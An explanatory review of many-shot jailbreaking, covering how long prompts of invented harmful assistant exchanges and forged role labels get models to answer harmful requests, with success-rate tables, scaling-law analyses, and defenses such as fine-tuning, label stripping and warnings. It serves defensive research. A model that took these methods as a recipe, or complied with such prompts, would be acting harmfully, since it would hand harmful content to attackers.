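# Training-Based and Prompt-Modification Defenses Against Many-Shot Jailbreaking

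## Many-shot jailbreaking and the places where it can be stopped

Jailbreaking means getting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a single prompt containing a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a real harmful question. A model that would refuse the question on its own may then answer it, because an answer continues the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and outside co-authors described the attack in April 2024, along with their first attempts to stop it.

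Most work since then has gone into two kinds of defense. A training-based defense changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model writes. A prompt-modification defense changes only the text the model receives.

### What the attack relies on

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's own summary of the research, puts the typical window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later some models took a million or more, which is now common. *OpenAI lança GPT-6 Astra com contexto de 1 milhão de tokens* (Batista, 2026) lists 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*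 lists 1 million for Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages.

Long context windows are useful partly because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations. The model will translate the next English word into French without being told to. People use the same ability for summaries, arithmetic and made-up tasks, so any defense that damaged it would make the model less useful.

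The attack turns this ability against safety training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). This teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The conversations follow a fixed format, with labels that mark who is speaking. The system role contains the developer's standing instructions, the user role contains what people type, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. The labels are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that serve a structural purpose and have no linguistic content. The appendix to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that each family of models has its own set, so a label that works in one model is only unusual text in another.

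Ackerman and Panickssery explain that the model learns in training to treat system text as authoritative and to expect anything from users, including rude words and harmful requests. Assistant text in training usually follows the rules, so a forged assistant turn that breaks them is a strong sign that the assistant behaves differently in this conversation. Role labels are not a firm barrier either, since experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) indicate that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by the labels around it.

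### The attack in outline

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training, to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled these question-and-answer pairs, called shots, formatted them as a dialogue, added the question they wanted answered and sent everything as a single query. In this form, the attack required an API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model, because the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites did not let users insert invented dialogue histories.

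The main target was Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of 2023. Anil and colleagues summed up the result by saying that the attack did nothing at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. The figures behind that summary are less even. In the longer version that they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, Anil and colleagues list the share of harmful answers for four kinds of request:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
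|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

In a separate test, the questions were harmless and the invented assistant replied with insults. Claude 2.0's rate of insulting answers passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. "Consistently" is therefore accurate for the insults but overstates the results for dangerous requests, where more than a quarter of attempts still failed in every category at the longest length in the table. However, the researchers saw no sign of the rates levelling off.

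OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B also adopted the behavior in the examples after about 128 shots. That comparison used yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, whose answers are much easier to extract than instructions for a weapon. A separate part of the team ran a harder test, using its own code to repeat the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, while the best of the other attacks on record had a 2% success rate.

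Those are all old models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones without any added defense. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers about 10% of the time at 32 shots. Two small models with downloadable weights did far worse, at 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (A table in the paper puts both of these figures at 32 shots, but the text puts the Llama figure at 64 and the Qwen figure at 256.) The large commercial models look much harder to attack this way, but a 10% rate is still high when an attacker can try again.

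Chen and colleagues also looked at why extra shots help the attack. They recorded how the two small models internally represented one harmful question as more shots were placed before it. After one shot, the representation was among those of questions the models refuse. By 16 shots it had moved to the harmless side, with the positions for 2, 4 and 8 shots in order between the two. They interpret this drift as a form of fine-tuning on harmful data that lasts only while the model processes the prompt. Their derivation is a first-order approximation that assumes small updates, so it supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it. The observed drift doesn't depend on the derivation.

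### How researchers measure success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, write it as

ASR = Σ I(Q_d) / |D|

where D is the set of harmful requests, Q_d is the attempt on request d, and I is 1 if a judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 if not. The formula hides a choice about retries. Some researchers average over several attempts per request, and others count a request as jailbroken if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the first method gives 10%, while the second gives about 65% after ten attempts.

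The judge is usually another language model. Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 with about a dozen hand-labelled examples so that it would sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. When they tested this classifier on 2,000 answers, it matched the human labels about 98% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of 60% from one of 20%, but not 2% from zero, the range where the better defenses end up.

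Papers also use different judges. The HarmBench rerun used GPT-4, which agreed with the benchmark's own labels on 91% of 200,000 samples, while Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Luo and Han conclude that automated judges still produce both false positives and false negatives, and that no judging method clearly agrees best with human judgments. A comparison between two defenses is most informative when the same researchers tested both with the same judge.

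A second measure, the negative log-likelihood, does not require a judge. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer, so a lower value means the model is closer to a jailbreak. It can fall even while the success rate is still zero, and it follows a power law as the number of shots increases.

### Where a defender can act

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 70,000 tokens containing 200 invented exchanges. The developer's first chance to stop it came months earlier, during training. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on examples of the attack can teach the model to refuse at the end of such a prompt. Only someone who has the weights can do this, but the protection is then part of the model wherever it runs. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that this suits models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't filter prompts on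 other people's machines. People who download the weights can also remove the protection with further training.

When a prompt reaches the developer's servers, a guardrail classifier can check it before the main model processes it. This separate model labels text safe or unsafe and can block a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for a model with a million-token window, describes safety classifiers that can decline requests. Claude Mythos 5, a limited-release model with the same capabilities, doesn't have them. A guardrail classifier is often a language model itself, so the invented exchanges in a many-shot prompt can disrupt it too. In the tests in *LongGuard* (2026), they disrupted one classifier so much that 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. A classifier can also check the main model's answer before the user receives it.

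The developer can instead let the prompt through and change its text. Input sanitization removes the special labels from what a user submits, so the invented turns are no longer labeled like real ones. Other methods add text to the prompt. The In-Context Defense places example refusals before the user's prompt, and the Cautionary Warning Defense places a warning in ordinary language before and after it. In one test on Claude 2.0, the Cautionary Warning Defense cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding text requires no access to the weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can do it.

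The last place to stop the attack is inside the model, as it reads the prompt. Each layer of the network turns the tokens into activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and a defender with access to the running model can push these numbers in a chosen direction. Ackerman and Panickssery tried many such adjustments against many-shot prompts, and each one either had too little effect or disturbed ordinary in-context learning along with the attack. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment that put varying amounts of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak. As the filler grew, the system prompt stopped helping and the model eventually did worse than with no system prompt, while adjustments to the activations at every token kept working. This shows that such a defense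 can work in a long prompt, but because the filler was ordinary prose, the experiment didn't test it against the many examples of harmful compliance that a many-shot prompt contains.

Other authors group the defenses a little differently. Luo and Han count six stages, because they separate checks on the prompt from checks on the answer and add a stage for revising answers. Chen and colleagues count three kinds of defense (training-time, input-side and activation-level) and treat filters as input-side. Keeping classifiers separate from prompt modification is still useful in practice, because a classifier that wrongly flags a harmless prompt can leave the user with no answer, whereas a needless warning in the prompt still lets the model respond.

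Some defenses act in two places. Anthropic reported its best early results from methods that both classify and modify the prompt, which suggests a classifier that picks out suspicious prompts and triggers a warning only for those. Ackerman and Panickssery combined fine-tuning with input sanitization. Half of their attack examples marked the invented turns with the model's real labels, and the other half used made-up substitutes, as an attacker would once a developer began stripping the real ones. Fine-tuning therefore covered the kind of prompt that sanitization lets through.

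### Why developers do not simply shorten the window

Anthropic said that limiting the context window is the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. The data roughly support this for the dangerous requests. The longest prompts for those requests used nearly 70,000 tokens for 205 shots, or about 340 tokens per shot. A window of 4,000 tokens, the standard size in early 2023, would hold about a dozen such shots, compared with nearly 3,000 for a window of a million tokens. Even with 16 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers less than 6% of the time in every category.

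To stop every version of the attack, a context-length limit would have to be shorter than the windows of 2023. Eliciting insults takes fewer and shorter examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery fitted 48 of them into 8,192 tokens. With that prompt, the judges rated no more than 4% of replies as appropriate from a Llama model that had not been trained to resist the attack. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak reduces the length it needs.

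Anil and colleagues dismiss shortening the context window in one sentence because it would make the model less useful, and Anthropic wanted a solution that kept the benefits of longer inputs. Microsoft did restrict the context of its search chatbot, Bing Chat, in early 2023, after its model, known as Sydney, behaved strangely in long conversations. But Anthropic now sells Claude Fable 5 for agents that work through long tasks in many steps, and with a 4,000-token window, such an agent would have access to only a few pages of its own work at a time.

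## The difference between delaying an attack and preventing it

As long as developers keep long context windows, a defense that works against 10 shots may still fail against 1,000, and testing every length is impractical. Anil and colleagues therefore looked for a formula linking the number of shots to the likelihood of a harmful answer. A developer can use such a formula to estimate whether a defense prevents the attack or only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

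### The power law

The formula predicts the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prewritten harmful answer after n shots, averaged over many questions and many random choices of shots. A probability of 37% corresponds to an NLL of 1, one in a thousand to 6.9, and one in a million to 13.8. On all their tasks, Anil and colleagues found that

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept, and a high intercept means the harmful answer is very unlikely when the prompt contains few shots. α sets the slope, which is how fast added shots make the answer more likely. A positive K is a floor where the curve levels off, however many shots the attacker adds.

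Strictly, the intercept is the value at one shot, because the formula goes to infinity at zero shots. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted parameter. This version stays finite at zero shots, and it fit the psychopathy questions well even with few shots.

Because the NLL moves before the success rate does, it can reveal a weakening defense early. With 1, 2 and 4 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 0.39% of deceptive requests each time (equivalent to one in 256) and to none of the violent or illegal ones, but the NLL was already falling over that range. Suppose a defense weakens until the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A test with 256 questions would probably still find no successes, but the NLL would have halved. Measuring the NLL also takes little compute, since a single pass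 over a prompt with 100 shots gives a reading for 100 answers. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which was not available for Google's models at the time.

The NLL is harder to interpret for long answers. A fully jailbroken model can put nearly all its probability on "yes", but a set of instructions can be worded in countless ways, so the NLL of any one wording stays well above zero. Anil and colleagues added up the NLL over every token of an answer, and the totals for malicious requests to Claude 2.0 ranged from roughly 400 to 560. Yet at 64 shots the model answered between 14% and 37% of such requests harmfully, so a high NLL doesn't prove that a model is safe. A developer has to find the NLL at which harmful answers start to appear for each set of questions.

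### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 1. Solving the formula for n gives the number of shots the attacker needs:

n = (C / (1 − K))^(1/α)

The last column assumes 340 tokens per shot, as in the longest prompts for Claude 2.0.

| Defense | C | α | K | Shots needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 81 | 28,000 |
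| Higher intercept | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 | 87,000 |
| Flatter slope | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | about 59,000 | 20 million |
| Low floor | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1,296 | 440,000 |
| Floor at the threshold | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | no number is enough | – |

With α at 0.25, raising the intercept C from 3 to 4 roughly triples the number of shots an attack needs. Anil and colleagues call the gain from a higher intercept exponential, which is right if the intercept means log C, since each unit added to log C multiplies the shots needed by about 55. An attacker who lowers log C by one unit reduces the shots needed by the same factor.

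The flatter slope also only delays the attack, though the delay is long enough to resemble prevention. Only a slope of zero or a floor at or above the threshold stops the attack at every length. A flatter slope also makes the number of shots needed more sensitive to the intercept. If an attacker lowers C from 3 to 2, that number falls from 59,000 to 1,024, which fit in a million-token window. With the original slope, the same change lowers it from 81 to 16.

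Forecasts like this are rough for the same reason. If the true slope in the first row were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the attack would need 243 shots, and if it were 0.3, it would need 39.

### Why the curve might have this shape

Anil and colleagues offer a toy model in which everything the shots contribute to the final question passes through one attention head. Attention heads are components of language models that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones by taking a weighted average. In the toy model, the head gives each of the n shots the same score, a_1, and gives a score of a_0 to the token that opens the prompt, which represents the model's starting state.

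To turn scores into weights, the head exponentiates each one and divides by the total. With c = e^(a_0 − a_1), the starting state keeps a weight of c/(n + c) and each shot gets 1/(n + c). The head's output is then

h_n = [c/(n + c)]·v_0 + [n/(n + c)]·m_n

where v_0 is what the starting state contributes and m_n is the average contribution of the n shots. As n grows, the output approaches v, the average over all possible shots.

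If the shots are identical, m_n equals v. The remaining gap is c/(n + c) times the difference between v_0 and v, which shrinks like 1/n for large n and gives an exponent of 1. If the shots differ, the average of n of them differs from v by about 1/√n, as with any random sample. This error is larger than the first, so the exponent is 1/2. Small changes in the head's output produce roughly proportional changes in the probability of a harmful answer, so the probability approaches its limit at the same rate. If that limit is above zero, the NLL also approaches its limit at this rate.

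Anil and colleagues corrected the second case in the NeurIPS version. The 1/√n errors cancel when averaged over many random prompts, leaving a term that shrinks like 1/n. The exponent for the average is therefore 1 in both cases, while 1/2 is the exponent for a single prompt's deviation from that average.

If the toy model is right, training that makes the head retain its starting state raises c. This widens the gap at every length but does not change the exponent, so it only delays the attack. Preventing the attack would require changing how the rest of the network responds to v.

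There is little evidence that real models work this way. Anil and colleagues left the test of the mechanism to future work, and the slopes they plotted for malicious requests are much flatter than 1 or 1/2. A drop from 560 to 400 over 64 shots implies an exponent of about 0.08, unless the curve has a large floor. They have better evidence that in-context learning also follows power laws on six harmless datasets, which cover subjects like trivia and logic. If the same parts of the network are responsible for both, it could be difficult to flatten the curve for harmful examples without also flattening it for useful ones.

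### The shots as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a different idea. They assume that a model has learned a fixed set of tasks, each with a prior probability, and that it uses the examples in a prompt to work out which task it faces. In the case of many-shot jailbreaking, one task might be "answer as a careful assistant" and another "answer anything". After each example, Bayes' rule multiplies each task's probability by the probability that the task gave to the example, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two tasks, the probability of the next harmful example after n of them is

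P(n) = [ρ_h·p_h^(rn+1) + ρ_s·p_s^(rn+1)] / [ρ_h·p_h^(rn) + ρ_s·p_s^(rn)]

Here ρ_h and ρ_s are the priors of the harmful and safe tasks, p_h and p_s are the probabilities that the two tasks assign to a harmful example, and r is a fitted parameter for how much the model learns from each example. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, but real shots differ.

Suppose the prior odds of the harmful task are one to a million and each shot doubles them. After 20 shots the odds are about even. If training cuts the prior odds another thousandfold, the attacker needs only 10 more shots to reach even odds. Once the prompt is long enough, the priors drop out of the formula and P(n) settles at p_h. The floor on the NLL is then −log p_h, and training can raise it only by changing the model's knowledge of the harmful task.

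Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five random generators to test whether later training changes a model's priors over the generators or its knowledge of each one. They then fine-tuned the models on one generator and used examples in the prompt to make them imitate the others again. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, and larger models needed more of it. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more of what the models knew about each generator, but it also damaged their knowledge of the one they were supposed to favor.

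Arora and colleagues then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but both versions produced it when given enough shots. The researchers suggest that instruction training may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to do more than shift the prior.

The data do not settle whether models reason this way. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points for their small models and used it to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the power law). On seven real models of up to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

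The assumption that every shot counts equally also looks too strong. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats evidence as growing like N^(1−d) for N examples, where d is a discount between 0 and 1. With the same kind of discount, *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models learn the structure of graphs from examples, puts the tipping point at

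N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d))

where b is the prior log-odds (negative for a skeptical model) and γ is the strength of the evidence. If d is 0.5, doubling the size of b quadruples the number of examples needed. A low prior is then worth more than the simple version implies, though it still only delays the switch. The same goes for steering, or pushing the model's activations away from a behavior, which in the *Belief Dynamics* experiments shifted the curve toward more examples.

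### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a related result by proof, a year before Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking. They assume that a model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight w, and a well-behaved one. They also assume that each further sentence written by the bad component provides, on average, at least β units of evidence that it is the one writing, however long the text already is. Under these assumptions, some prompt of

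(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's behavior score to within ε of the bad component's own worst-case bound.

This holds for any w above zero, and the formula depends on w only through its logarithm. For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With log(1/w) at 18, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a little over four sentences. If better training cut w from one in 66 million to about one in 4 quadrillion, it would give eight sentences.

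Training might even undo part of this gain. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, β was about five times larger for a chat model trained on human feedback than for the same model before that training. They conjecture that the bad behavior became rarer but also easier to tell apart from other behavior, so each sentence of it had more effect.

Placing a protective prompt before the attack also provably increases the attack length that guarantees success, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. In a test on Llama 2 13B, the attack needed about one more sentence to overcome the default protective prompt. In a real conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also lengthen the attack needed. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this obstacle because the attacker writes the assistant's replies as well.

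The theorem limits actual products less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply when training removes a behavior completely or when a separate classifier blocks the prompt. The proof builds its prompts by sampling from the bad component, which no attacker can do directly, so the experiments used models fine-tuned to behave badly instead. Wolf and colleagues tested behaviors that show up in single sentences, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Usable instructions for a weapon would take far more text, and they say that longer outputs would need a different scoring function.

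### When a delay is good enough

Anil and colleagues argue that raising the intercept without lowering the slope "only temporarily" delays the attack. A defense that leaves the slope unchanged can still succeed, however, because prompt length is limited. In the worked example, a million-token window holds just under 3,000 shots, so a defense that raised C to about 7.4 would make the attack need more shots than the window holds, even with the slope still at 0.25. Anil and colleagues concede that this might be enough for a product with a bounded window. A provider can also accept shorter prompts than its model could handle, and Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

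Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened their model's slope, and from the new slope they projected that harmful answers to one set of questions would begin at around 256 shots. That is about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they worked with, so within that window delaying the attack would have the same effect as preventing it.

But 32,000 tokens is a small fraction of what current models accept. When context windows grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, attackers got 250 times as much space, and with a slope of 0.25 a developer would have had to quadruple C to offset this. The problem may be worse for larger models, which tended to have steeper slopes in the Claude 2.0 family. If α rose from 0.25 to 0.35, the attack that needed 256 shots would need only about 50.

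Attackers can also lower the intercept directly by combining the shots with another jailbreak. If that brought C from 7.4 back down to 4, an attack that had been too long for the window would fit more than ten times over. A developer who relies on a higher intercept therefore has to leave a wide margin below the length limit and measure again whenever the window grows or a new jailbreak appears.

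## Training the model to refuse after many harmful examples

To prevent the attack rather than just delay it, a developer needs training that flattens the slope or raises the floor. Two experiments got different results on whether fine-tuning can do that. Anil and colleagues trained models to answer harmlessly after many-shot prompts, and found that the intercept rose while the slope stayed the same. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery tried a similar method on a small open model, and the slope rose to about zero or above on most of their tests. The difference probably comes from the details of the training rather than a dispute between rival groups, since Nina Panickssery worked on both papers.

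### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues first studied a chat model's usual training. They took copies of a model from several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations, and measured how likely each copy was to give a harmful answer after different numbers of shots.

Both kinds of training raised the intercept but did not lower the slope, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. The intercept rose more during reinforcement learning, where the NLL of insulting answers ranged from roughly 100 to 160, compared with 100 to 120 during supervised fine-tuning.

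Part of that rise could have been an artifact of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more confident in its preferred wording, which leaves less probability for every other wording, harmful or not. The NLL of a prewritten insult could therefore rise even if the model were just as willing to insult people. To test this, the researchers rescored Claude 2.0 at six temperatures. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The best setting lowered the NLL by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so overconfidence explains at most a small part of the rise.

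The researchers concluded that standard training is good enough against short versions of the attack but fails against long ones. Standard training data contains few conversations in which the assistant has already misbehaved dozens of times, so the obvious next step was to add some.

### Training on the attack itself

For the supervised version, Anil and colleagues built training prompts of 1 to 10 shots followed by a final question. The questions in the shots, the answers in the shots and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. In one, for example, an assistant gives harmful answers to harmless questions and is then asked a harmful question. The model was trained to give a harmless answer in all eight. The researchers wanted it to behave well whatever the shots contained, without losing its ability to work with long prompts.

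The researchers trained the model on up to about a billion tokens of prompts in which many harmful examples were followed by a refusal. They then tested it with up to 30 shots, three times as many as in the longest training prompt. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely at every prompt length tested. But adding shots with harmful answers still made another harmful answer more likely, and the power-law exponent, which describes how quickly that likelihood rises with more shots, barely changed.

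The same training did flatten the curve when the shots contained harmless answers. Extra shots eventually stopped making a harmless answer more likely, because the model already gave such answers without examples. The method could therefore remove the effect of examples on behavior that the model had fully learned, but it did not stop the model from picking up harmful behavior from the prompt.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own answers, and a second model, trained on human or AI judgments of which answers are better, scored them. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. Since these attacks could still work on the model at the start, it would produce some harmful answers and learn from the low scores they received.

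Training started from a version of Claude Instant that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The NeurIPS version of the paper describes the same model as "a smaller Claude 2.0 instance". Over 200 training steps, the intercept rose but the slope again did not change. Changing the share of attack prompts, up to half of the training mix, made no qualitative difference. The floor K also did not shift significantly in either kind of training, which rules out the other route to prevention.

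Harmless answers also became less likely during reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues suspect that general examples of helpful behavior in the training mix shifted the model's style away from the prewritten answers used for scoring. If so, the same shift may have inflated the gain against harmful answers, which were also prewritten. This makes the intercept a less reliable sign of progress, so the unchanged slope matters more.

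The researchers left open the possibility that a qualitatively different training method would do better, but they expected that it would be hard to find one without side effects.

### A small experiment with a different result

Ackerman and Panickssery trained all layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, on about 4,000 examples. They went through the data once on a single GPU, which a university lab could also do.

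In the attack examples, an invented assistant either answered harmful questions (8 to 49 shots per prompt) or insulted the user (8 to 65 shots). The researchers drew 24 target questions for each length, so if they used every length in both ranges, about 2,400 of the 4,000 examples were attacks. Each attack example ended with the response the model should have given, either a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were normal conversations about science and everyday matters, plus a few puzzles in which the model had to continue a number sequence from examples. The researchers included these to preserve the model's conversation skills and in-context learning, which mostly held up.

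Half of the attacks used made-up role labels. These attacks placed the whole invented conversation inside a user message, and the labels varied between prompts and sometimes within one.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which here is the NLL of the text that the model should learn to write. The trainer chooses which tokens count toward the loss. For normal conversations, Ackerman and Panickssery counted every assistant reply. Doing the same for an attack with 48 shots and real labels would have trained the model on 48 harmful answers for every refusal, so in attack examples they counted only the final response. The harmful answers remained in the context, but the training did not reward the model for predicting them.

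The main test used 100 attack prompts for each of four sets of questions. Two sets used new examples from the sources of the training data, and the other two contained harmful questions from elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of appropriate replies at the longest length tested, 28 shots for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others. A range means that the two judges differed. "Labels stripped" means that input sanitization was applied, so the attacker had to use made-up labels.

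| Test set | Untuned | Untuned, labels stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, labels stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack at these lengths. On the first set, the fine-tuned model scored 98%, no lower than its score with no shots, so the few remaining failures probably have little to do with the shots. The results on the second and third sets are encouraging because the model had not trained on questions from those sources.

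One hundred prompts per set are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and even zero failures are compatible with 3%. The model also always picked the most likely next token when writing its replies. Commercial chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so an attacker who asks repeatedly may get an unlikely harmful reply that this test would never show.

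The slopes distinguish this experiment from the earlier one. Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the logarithm of the NLL per token, and their figures fit straight lines whose slopes give the change per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means that more shots help the attacker.

| Test set | Untuned, labels stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, labels stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
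| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002, so additional shots no longer helped the attacker on three of the four sets. On the second set, they made a harmful answer less likely. The model seems to have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a warning sign. In the Bayesian picture of the attack, this changes what the shots are evidence for, which is a bigger change than lowering the prior.

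The exception was the harmful questions that most resembled the training data, where one would expect the training to work best. On those questions the slope stayed clearly negative, and fine-tuning delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

### Stripping the role labels

Input sanitization worked surprisingly well without training. After it removed the real labels, 99% to 100% of the untuned model's replies to harmful questions were appropriate. A developer concerned only with dangerous information and prompts of this length might conclude that fine-tuning is unnecessary.

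The results on insults show why that would be rash. At 4 shots, sanitization made no clear difference. The untuned model replied appropriately 58% of the time with real labels and 49% to 60% of the time with made-up ones. At 48 shots, sanitization helped, but most replies were still insulting. The two judges also disagreed by 19 percentage points here, far more than anywhere else, so many of the replies were probably borderline.

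Ackerman and Panickssery write that sanitization flattened the slope on all four sets, but their table shows no significant change on the insult set, where the slope was −0.013 with or without the real labels. The benefit there came from a higher intercept, so a longer prompt should overcome it.

An experiment in the NeurIPS paper by Anil and colleagues shows how a model can adapt to unfamiliar speaker labels. The researchers averaged the difference between Claude 2.0's activations at real user labels and at real assistant labels over 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction inside the model that separates the two speakers. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each fruit name moved along that direction toward the speaker it stood for, even when the assistant spoke first.

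If Llama does the same, stripping the labels removes information that the model can recover from the shots. That would help most against short attacks in which the model hasn't yet identified the speakers, but for insults the benefit was larger at 48 shots than at 4. Anil and colleagues also found that changing the labels seemed to make the attack on Claude 2.0 stronger. So the large benefit of sanitization for harmful questions may be specific to Llama, or to the labels in this test.

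Adding sanitization to fine-tuning barely reduced the number of failures the judges found, because fine-tuning alone had left so few. On three of the sets, the combination made harmful answers slightly less likely than fine-tuning alone did, and the difference was statistically significant. On the insults, for example, it raised the log NLL from 0.36 to 0.39. The stronger argument for using both is that each covers some of the other's gaps, since sanitization can still work against a kind of harmful request that fine-tuning missed.

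### Why the two experiments disagree

The amount of training is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to a billion tokens and saw no change in the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery used 4,000 examples of no more than 8,192 tokens each, or at most 33 million tokens in total. This also counts against Arora and colleagues' suggestion that safety training only shifts the model's prior because it uses too little computation. The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

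Differences in measurement don't explain much either. Anil and colleagues added up the NLL over a whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token, but dividing by the length of the answer mostly changes the intercept. A general increase in the NLL can also look like a flatter slope on a logarithmic scale. For example, if some shots halve the NLL from 2 to 1, and training adds 2 at every number of shots, the same shots cut it from 4 to 3, which is only a quarter. This could account for part of the flattening, but it can't produce a zero or positive slope, and the fine-tuned Llama had both.

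Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the made-up labels in half of their attack examples, and Anil and colleagues describe no such labels in their training data. With a fixed format, a model can learn a narrow rule for responding to one kind of prompt. When the labels vary, the examples have in common only that another assistant misbehaves and the real one should not join in. A model that learns this more general rule should be less sensitive to how many times the other assistant misbehaved. The fruit-name experiment makes this explanation more plausible because it shows that a model builds up an idea of who "the assistant" is as it reads, and training could act on that process.

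The training attacks also differed in length, with up to 65 shots in one experiment and up to 10 in Anil and colleagues'. With only 10 shots to resist, a model could meet the training target just by becoming more reluctant overall, which would raise the intercept and leave the slope unchanged. But this explanation has a problem, because going from 1 shot to 10 is a little over three doublings and going from 8 to 65 is about three, so both models saw attacks of quite different lengths with the same correct response. If variety in length were enough to flatten the slope, Anil and colleagues should have seen a flat stretch up to 10 shots and a decline after that, but they report an exponent that hardly changed.

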